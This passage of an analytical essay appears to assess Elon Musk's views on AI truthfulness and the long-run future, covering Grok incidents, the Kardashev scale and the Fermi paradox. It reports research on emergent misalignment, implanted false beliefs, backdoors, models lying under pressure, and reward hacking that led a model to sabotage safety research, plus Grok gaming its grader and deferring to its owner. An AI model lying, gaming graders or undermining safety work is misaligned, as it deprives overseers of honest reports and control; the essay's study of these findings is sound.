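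So training a model to say false things can make it broadly bad, which is close to what Musk predicted. But these models probably had not come to believe the falsehoods. Some of the reasoning models wrote in their notes that they were playing a "bad boy persona", which suggests they had learned to act like someone who gives bad advice. Betley and colleagues also trained a model on examples in which the assistant wrote the same insecure code, but for a user who said it was for a security class they were teaching. That model did not become malicious. Since the code was the same in both cases, the harm must have come from what the examples implied about the assistant's character.

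The finding also gives some support to a worry that Alexander dismissed in 2023. Musk had cited the "Waluigi effect", the idea that teaching a model to be good also teaches it how to be the exact opposite. It is named after the evil counterpart of Nintendo's Luigi. Alexander answered that the effect was very hard to produce in practice and that ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained hard against Nazism, never started praising Hitler. Two years later, a small amount of fine-tuning produced something like it, though the trigger was training on bad answers rather than good ones.

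Slocum, Minder, Dumas and colleagues studied false belief more directly in *Believe It or Not* (2025). They had a language model write many documents that all took the same invented fact for granted, then fine-tuned another model on them. They tested how deeply the second model held the belief by asking it questions several steps removed from the fact, challenging it to defend its answers, and comparing its internal activity with that for things it knew. The false beliefs often passed all these tests. Falsehoods that clashed with basic knowledge of the world took hold much less well, and the model's internal activity for them differed from that for things it knew.

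This result fits poorly with Musk's mechanism. An implanted belief that conflicted badly with everything else the model knew usually stayed shallow and gave way under questioning, rather than driving the model to terrible conclusions. However, the researchers were measuring depth of belief, not looking for dangerous behaviour. They also implanted single facts in finished models, whereas Musk is talking about a model trained from the start on a whole worldview.

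Wrong information can also spread through a model without making it malicious. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on archaic bird names. It then began to answer unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century, and listed the telegraph as a recent invention. Such a model would be unreliable in ways its developer had not foreseen, which is a real safety problem, but it would be confused rather than hostile.

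### Grok as the test case

Musk has been able to try out his principle at his own AI company, xAI. In May 2025, a month before the talk, its chatbot Grok began telling X users about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts on unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's standing instructions without authorisation to make it give a specific answer on a political topic. Musk warns against this kind of political instruction to an AI. xAI responded by publishing Grok's instructions so that outsiders could inspect them.

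In the week of the talk, Grok told a user that political violence from the right had been more frequent and deadlier than violence from the left since 2016. Musk called this "objectively false", said that Grok was parroting the established media, and promised to work on it. On 21 June he went further, announcing that xAI would use its next model to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding what was missing and deleting errors, and then retrain Grok on the result. The plan follows from his argument about lies on the internet if the rewriting is accurate. Otherwise, the retraining would implant false beliefs on an enormous scale, and experiments by Slocum and colleagues suggest that these beliefs would often persist.

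On 8 July, Grok attacked Jews in a series of posts on X and repeatedly called itself "MechaHitler". Fortune attributed the episode to Musk's haste in catching up with OpenAI. A few days earlier, xAI had told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Yudkowsky and Soares blame that instruction and treat the outcome as proof that nobody can engineer exact desires into an AI. On 12 July, xAI gave a somewhat different explanation, saying that Grok had also been running on old instructions for 16 hours. These told it not to fear offending the politically correct and to match the tone of the post it was answering, so it answered extremists in an extremist tone.

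Both explanations may be partly right, but xAI's better explains how the posts reinforced one another. It also does more to undermine the idea that politically incorrect speech is a mark of truthfulness. A model told to be blunt can be blunt about false claims as easily as true ones. Musk complained that Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated", which is a failure of honesty.

xAI released Grok 4 the day after those posts, and users soon noticed a different kind of deference. The programmer Simon Willison asked the model which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Before answering, it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject. Nothing in its published instructions told it to. xAI explained that the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, and had therefore looked for those of its company or its owner. The company added an instruction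 that Grok's answers should come from its own analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. A model that settles a disputed question by looking up its owner's view is not seeking truth in any ordinary sense, and it had apparently picked up the habit without anyone intending it.

These incidents do not show how often Grok is dishonest. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal, Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced a test that measures how often models lie under pressure. Researchers first ask a model a neutral question to find out what it believes. They then pressure it to say otherwise, for example by casting it as the publicist of a fraudulent music festival and having a journalist ask whether customers lost their money. An answer counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's earlier one, even if the earlier one was mistaken, so the test measures honesty separately from accuracy. Among the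 30 models in the original study, larger ones were more accurate but no more honest. Grok 2 had the worst result, lying in 63 per cent of cases. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best, but was honest less than half of the time.

Later versions of Grok did better, though not steadily. xAI reported a lying rate of 43 per cent for Grok 4 and 49 per cent for the reasoning version of Grok 4.1, released in November 2025. Its August 2025 safety policy required a rate below 50 per cent for release, so Grok 4.1 only just passed. The test is harsh, since users may legitimately ask a model to play a publicist, and a developer could reasonably choose to allow it. But that is an odd choice for a company whose founder considers strict adherence to truth the most important thing in AI safety.

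xAI has also had few people working on the problem. Mowshowitz quotes reporting by The Verge from early 2026, in which a former employee called safety "a dead org" at the company. Musk replied that safety there is everyone's job, and that he did not want a powerless department whose purpose was to reassure outsiders. He has a point about powerless departments. Still, somebody has to run the tests and decide what happens when a model does badly on them.

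Musk came across a version of this difficulty himself. At the owners' event in October 2026, he said he had been reading the records of a new Grok's reinforcement learning. Some questions were ambiguous or had no settled answer, and for others the official answer was wrong. In those cases, the grading program would mark Grok's right answer as an error, and Grok would then try one reply after another until something passed. Musk said its reasoning read like that of a person answering with a gun to their head. He agreed with Anthropic that developers should treat AI well, and worried that a superintelligence might take revenge for mistreatment.

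Those graders also pose a more immediate risk. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues at Anthropic let a model learn to cheat on programming tests. Its behaviour also worsened in ways that nobody had rewarded, and in one test it tried to sabotage safety research about 12 per cent of the time. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it cheated just as much, but its other bad behaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. A grader that rejects right answers likewise rewards a model for passing rather than for being right, so Musk's complaint about Grok's training is better supported than his theory about contradictions.

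xAI can fix a wrong answer in physics or mathematics by checking it again. The question Grok answered in June 2025, about which side commits more political violence, is harder to grade. People first have to decide which acts count as political, which years to include and whose records to trust, and a company that makes those choices badly will train its model either to repeat the mistake or to say whatever satisfies the grader.

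## Humanity's long-run future

Musk expects machines to do nearly all of the world's work and thinking. If he is right, the values that developers train into AI will matter a great deal. When Tan asked him about the next hundred years, Musk said he hoped civilisation would still exist by then. He predicted that if it does, there will be at least five humanoid robots for every person, and perhaps ten.

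### Robots and a much larger economy

At today's population, Musk's forecast means 40 to 80 billion robots. In July 2025 he planned to build Optimus, Tesla's humanoid, in "legions" of 5,000, as Hetzner (2025) reported in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*. Going from one legion to 40 billion robots takes 23 doublings, so if the number doubled every year, the forecast would come true well within the century.

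Tesla has had trouble with the first few doublings. *Elon Musk makes the case for why his $2.2 trillion tech empire* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Optimus kept falling behind its production schedule. In January 2026, Musk expected manufacturing to be "agonizingly slow" at first. That same week, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he predicted that robots able to look after children and elderly parents would be on sale to the public within a couple of years.

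Musk told the students that the economy would grow to more than ten times its present size, provided that AI does not kill everyone or itself. Even without humanoid robots, the world economy would grow tenfold in 78 years at 3 per cent a year, roughly its recent pace. Robots could make this happen much sooner. Fewer than half of the world's people have jobs, so 40 billion robots would outnumber human workers by more than ten to one. If each robot did as much as a human worker, output could rise tenfold, as long as supplies of energy and raw materials kept up.

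Musk described what this would mean for ordinary people in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026). Work would become optional, like growing vegetables when the shops sell better ones, and the Treasury would send people cheques. The magazine's editor, Zanny Minton Beddoes, objected that this would cause inflation. Musk replied that prices depend on the ratio of money to goods, so a government can safely create money as long as output grows faster. He is right about a world where output has already grown enormously. But someone who loses a job before then needs the money before there is much more to buy, and Musk conceded that the road would be bumpy. His answer also leaves open who would own the robots.

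### The Kardashev calculation

Musk thinks the economy will be thousands or even millions of times larger than today's if humanity or its descendants reach Type II on the Kardashev scale, which means using all the energy of their star. He expects those descendants to be mostly machines. He told the students that humanity has so far reached 1 or 2 per cent of Type I, which means using all the energy of a planet.

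That is too high on either of the usual definitions of a Type I civilization. One sets the threshold at the power of all the sunlight that reaches Earth, and the other, proposed by the astronomer Carl Sagan, sets it lower, at 10^16 watts.

| Amount of power | Watts | Humanity's present use as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's present use | 2 × 10^13 | |
| Type I, Sagan's version | 10^16 | 0.2% |
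| Type I, all sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10^17 | About 0.01% |
| A millionth of the Sun's output | 3.8 × 10^20 | About one part in 19 million |
| Type II, the Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10^26 | About a twentieth of a trillionth |

Musk was therefore too generous by a factor of at least five, and perhaps of more than a hundred. Sagan also turned the scale into a formula, K = (log10 P − 6)/10, where P is power in watts. For 2 × 10^13 watts the logarithm is 13.3, so humanity stands at 0.73. That sounds close to 1, but because the scale is logarithmic, energy use would still have to grow 500-fold, which takes more than 300 years at 2 per cent a year. (Nikolai Kardashev, who devised the scale in 1964, set Type I at about the energy humanity was using then. By his own definition, people passed it long ago.)

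Musk's estimate for Type II was more accurate. He said a Type II civilisation would have a billion times the energy of a Type I, perhaps closer to a trillion. The Sun's output is about 2.2 billion times the sunlight that reaches Earth, so his first figure is roughly right and his second is far too high. His forecast of an economy millions of times larger than today's seems modest by comparison, since a Type II civilisation would have 19 trillion times the energy people use now.

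By June 2026 Musk was comparing humanity's energy use directly with the Sun's output. In *Elon Musk explains why Starship is key to harnessing the Sun's power* (2026), he says that people use less than a trillionth of that output, which is correct, and discusses what it would take to reach a millionth. A millionth is more than 2,000 times all the sunlight that hits Earth, so nobody could collect it on the ground. This is the long-range argument for putting solar panels, and the computers they power, into orbit. In February 2026 Musk predicted that there would be more AI capacity in orbit than on Earth within five years because it would be cheaper to run there (Ma, 2026, *Musk predicts more AI capacity will be in orbit than on earth*).

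His claim about human minds rests on the same arithmetic. Euronews reported that he had already told a Milken Institute conference that biological intelligence would eventually make up less than 1 per cent of the total. He told the students that at Type II the human share might be a billionth, even if everyone had an IQ of 1,000. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so eight billion brains use about 1.6 × 10^11 watts. To reduce the human share to 1 per cent, machines that thought as efficiently as brains would need a hundred times that power, or about four-fifths of all the energy people now use. At Type II, today's brains would account for less than one part in two million billion of the total power. Musk's billionth is roughly two million times larger, which allows for a much larger and cleverer population.

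All this treats intelligence as a quantity that adds up, like power. IQ scores rank people against each other, so two people with an IQ of 100 do not add up to one with an IQ of 200. Shares of computing are measurable, but a small share of the world's computing does not by itself mean a small share of control, or of whatever makes a civilisation worth having.

### Mars and the silent sky

Musk's case for settling Mars begins with the Fermi paradox. He thought the lack of any sign of aliens suggests that intelligence may be very rare, and that Earth may have the only example in the galaxy. He compared consciousness to a tiny candle in a vast darkness. He argued that something so rare should not depend on a single planet, and that a second inhabited planet would also push people to improve their spacecraft until they could reach other stars. He thought people could move enough material to Mars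 in about 30 years for a settlement to sustain itself, meaning that it would keep growing even if supply ships from Earth stopped coming.

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) gives good support to the first step of this argument. People usually estimate the number of civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying seven factors, such as the rate at which stars form, the fraction of suitable planets on which life begins, and how long a civilisation lasts. Most use a single best guess for each factor, and the paper shows with a toy example how badly this can mislead. Suppose the chance of a civilisation arising at a star is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. If every factor is set to the middle value, 0.1, the chance is one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilisations, and an empty galaxy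 is all but impossible. But if each factor is drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21 per cent of the time, because a few low draws are enough to make civilisations extremely rare.

They then did the same with realistic ranges for the real factors. Before considering the silence, they put the chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy at 52 per cent. After considering it, they put the chance at 53 to 99.6 per cent for the galaxy and 39 to 85 per cent for the observable universe. The low figures are based only on the failure to detect signals from nearby stars, while the high ones also take into account that nobody seems to have settled this part of the galaxy. The results depend heavily on the uncertainty about the origin of life, which they set at some 200 orders of magnitude.

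In the gloomier explanation that Tan raised, self-destruction is the Great Filter, the step that almost no civilisation survives. The silence is poor evidence for this, and hardly any reason to expect humanity to die out early. As Sandberg and colleagues point out, self-destruction would have to be almost perfectly reliable, since even if 99 per cent of civilisations wiped themselves out, the rest could still be numerous enough to notice. The silence is better evidence that life rarely starts. When they updated their estimates to account for it, the typical figure for how often life begins fell by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, while the typical lifespan of a civilisation fell by about half at most.

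AI is an even worse candidate for the filter. *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (Lewis, 2015) quotes an aside to this effect by Robin Hanson, the economist who proposed the filter. An AI that wiped out its makers would probably go on to use the resources of space, so the absence of visible alien machines would still need explaining. An AI that also destroyed itself, the case Musk mentioned in passing, would leave the sky empty, but this would have to happen almost every time. This argument doesn't make AI any safer, but it does mean that nobody can estimate the danger from the absence of visible aliens.

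Even without the paradox, the possibility that human civilisation could die out is a reason to want a backup on another planet. How much a backup helps depends on the threat. Suppose each planet has a 1 per cent chance per century of losing its civilisation, from causes that cannot reach the other. The chance of losing both in the same century is then one in 10,000. Asteroid impacts fit this description well and nuclear war fairly well, but threats that can travel between planets do not. Arena's *The Silicon Man* recounts that in 2012 Musk explained his plan for Mars to Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, who answered that a superintelligence trying to destroy humanity could follow people there. Musk had not thought of that and was speechless.

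The objection is even more serious on Musk's own timetable. A settlement that still needs supply ships is no backup, because the deliveries would stop if civilisation on Earth ended. Musk estimates that Mars would no longer need them in the mid-2050s, but he expects AI to exceed all human minds combined by about 2031. If AI turned hostile soon afterwards, it could doom the settlement by cutting off supplies from Earth, without having to reach Mars.

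### The odds of annihilation

When Musk gave the students his 10 to 20 per cent chance of annihilation, he said he was agreeing with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in 2023 and began warning about AI. Musk did not explain where the figure came from, and he has used it for different outcomes. In October 2024, Fortune reported, he gave the same range for the chance that AI "goes bad", which could include outcomes other than extinction. In PolitiQuote's *I think it's 80%, maybe 90% likely to be awesome*, a clip from another 2025 interview, he describes the remaining 10 per cent as a "not awesome situation like Terminator".

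Musk told the students that the other 80 to 90 per cent was the chance of a great outcome, which left no room for a mixed or disappointing future. Rebecca Charbonneau, a historian at the American Institute of Physics whom Rogelberg quotes, thinks this habit is common among technology leaders. She argues that because they see only limitless prosperity or collapse, they can justify escalating a technology whatever the consequences. Musk's odds fit her description, but even if he is wrong to consider only the two extremes, that does not make the bad one less likely.

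Musk told the students that he had given SpaceX less than a 10 per cent chance of success when he founded it, and that he had warned recruits it would probably fail. Those recruits could turn him down, but the rest of humanity has no such choice about AI. A 10 per cent chance of annihilation is equivalent, on average, to about 800 million deaths. When Minton Beddoes asked him in July 2026 whether he would board one of his own rockets at those odds, he answered, "Yes, but let's say you can't do anything about it."

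### Participant or spectator

Musk had given the students the same reason for building AI despite the danger: it was coming whatever he did, so he would rather be a participant than a spectator. Podex adds that the people who build the early versions of a technology shape what it becomes. That would be a good reason to take part, but Musk did not give it in the conversation. His remarks at the launch of Grok 4 three weeks later suggest a different motive, one he could satisfy without building AI. Hetzner reported him saying that even if AI was not going to be good, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen".

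Even if someone will certainly build superintelligence eventually, it still matters how soon and how carefully they do it. Musk's argument for joining in works only if his joining leaves both about the same, or does enough good to make up for the difference. His own later remarks are the best evidence that joining can matter a great deal. He told The Economist that he created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, which then had more or less a monopoly. Some of OpenAI's staff later left to found Anthropic, which he considered the leader in AI by July 2026. "It seems like my actions have really accelerated AI," he said, adding that this was not his intention. He concluded that all roads lead to acceleration and that he might as well join in. But if founding one laboratory had such large effects, his decisions plainly make a difference, and staying out would have had some value.

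xAI did not necessarily have the same effect. AI chips were scarce in 2024, and Musk's rivals could not have the ones he put in Memphis. Over several years, though, another rich customer encourages chipmakers to expand, and another rival gives every company a reason to release its models sooner. The longer-run effect is probably larger. It can be weighed against the benefit Tan mentioned, that no single person controls the technology. That benefit was a strong argument for a second company in 2015, but a much weaker one for yet another in 2023.

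Besides being a participant or a spectator, a person can try to slow or regulate AI. Musk had signed the call for a pause in 2023, and the government job he had just left gave him a rare chance to press for rules on AI.

In July 2026 Musk made a useful proposal for participants in AI development. The leading companies would hold a call about safety every few weeks and give their competitors a week or two to test each new model before its release. Fortune (2026) noted that he did not want the government to do the reviewing. It would step in only if a company refused to fix a serious danger. Competitors have the skill to find faults and a motive to report them, but they would also have a motive to exaggerate them, since delaying a release helps them. Musk had so far put the idea only to Hassabis.

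A month later he gave a new version of the argument to the staff of Cursor, a maker of programming software that SpaceX had just bought for $60 billion. He said that AI will inevitably become impossible to control, so SpaceX must build it before others do. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, asks why it should matter who comes first if nobody can keep control. One answer is that the first builder might choose the values the AI has when control ends. But the developer would have to be able to instil values reliably, and xAI could not reliably keep Grok from praising Hitler. The first system would also have to stay ahead of the others, which Musk had told the students not to expect.

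### From a warning to a measure of success

Musk has called humanity a bootloader, a program with nothing more to do once it has started the main one, for more than a decade, but his attitude to the idea has changed. In August 2014 he wrote, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence," and added that this was unfortunately more and more probable. In April 2025 he repeated the idea without expressing hope or regret. At AI Startup School that June, he joked to the students about humanity asking, "Was I a good bootloader?" IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that by October 2026 he was saying humanity's success could involve spreading superintelligence beyond Earth, though he still had concerns about safety.

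His view of who will be in charge has moved the same way. He told The Economist that humans are unlikely to be in control in ten years, because the gap between AI and people will be far wider than the gap between people and chimpanzees. The comparison is incomplete because AI developers have at least some chance to design AI and choose what it will want, while chimpanzees had no such chance with humans. When Minton Beddoes reminded him that he had once feared people would end up as pet Labradors, he said that Labradors are pretty happy. The best picture of the future he knew was Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which vastly superior machines run a society of comfortable people. She thought the people in the novels had little say over anything, but Musk replied that they had some, "in their small way".

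The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* says that optimism serves Musk's interests, since his companies sell the AI and the robots. That is true, though he also admitted that he can go from exhilaration to terror in a single day.

Minton Beddoes also observed that Musk now seemed keener on the Moon, as a base for launching AI satellites, than on Mars. He did not deny it, but said he wanted to do whatever would "propagate consciousness into the future to the maximum degree possible", and he still spoke of settling both. The Moon is better for launching satellites because it is days away and has a sixth of Earth's gravity. It is a worse refuge than Mars because a war on Earth could reach it more easily. If Musk's priorities have shifted to the Moon, he is therefore putting the expansion of AI ahead of protecting people.

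Advanced Television's *Musk* (2026) summarises his answer as a mission to preserve "human consciousness", but he did not say "human". In June 2025, he had said that living on several planets would prolong consciousness or intelligence, whether biological or digital. This is how he can count it as success if humanity is a bootloader for digital intelligence. Conscious machines can spread consciousness to other stars without people, but machines that are merely intelligent could fill the galaxy without bringing any consciousness to it. There is no agreed test for consciousness in a machine, so humanity would have to hand over without knowing which kind it had started.
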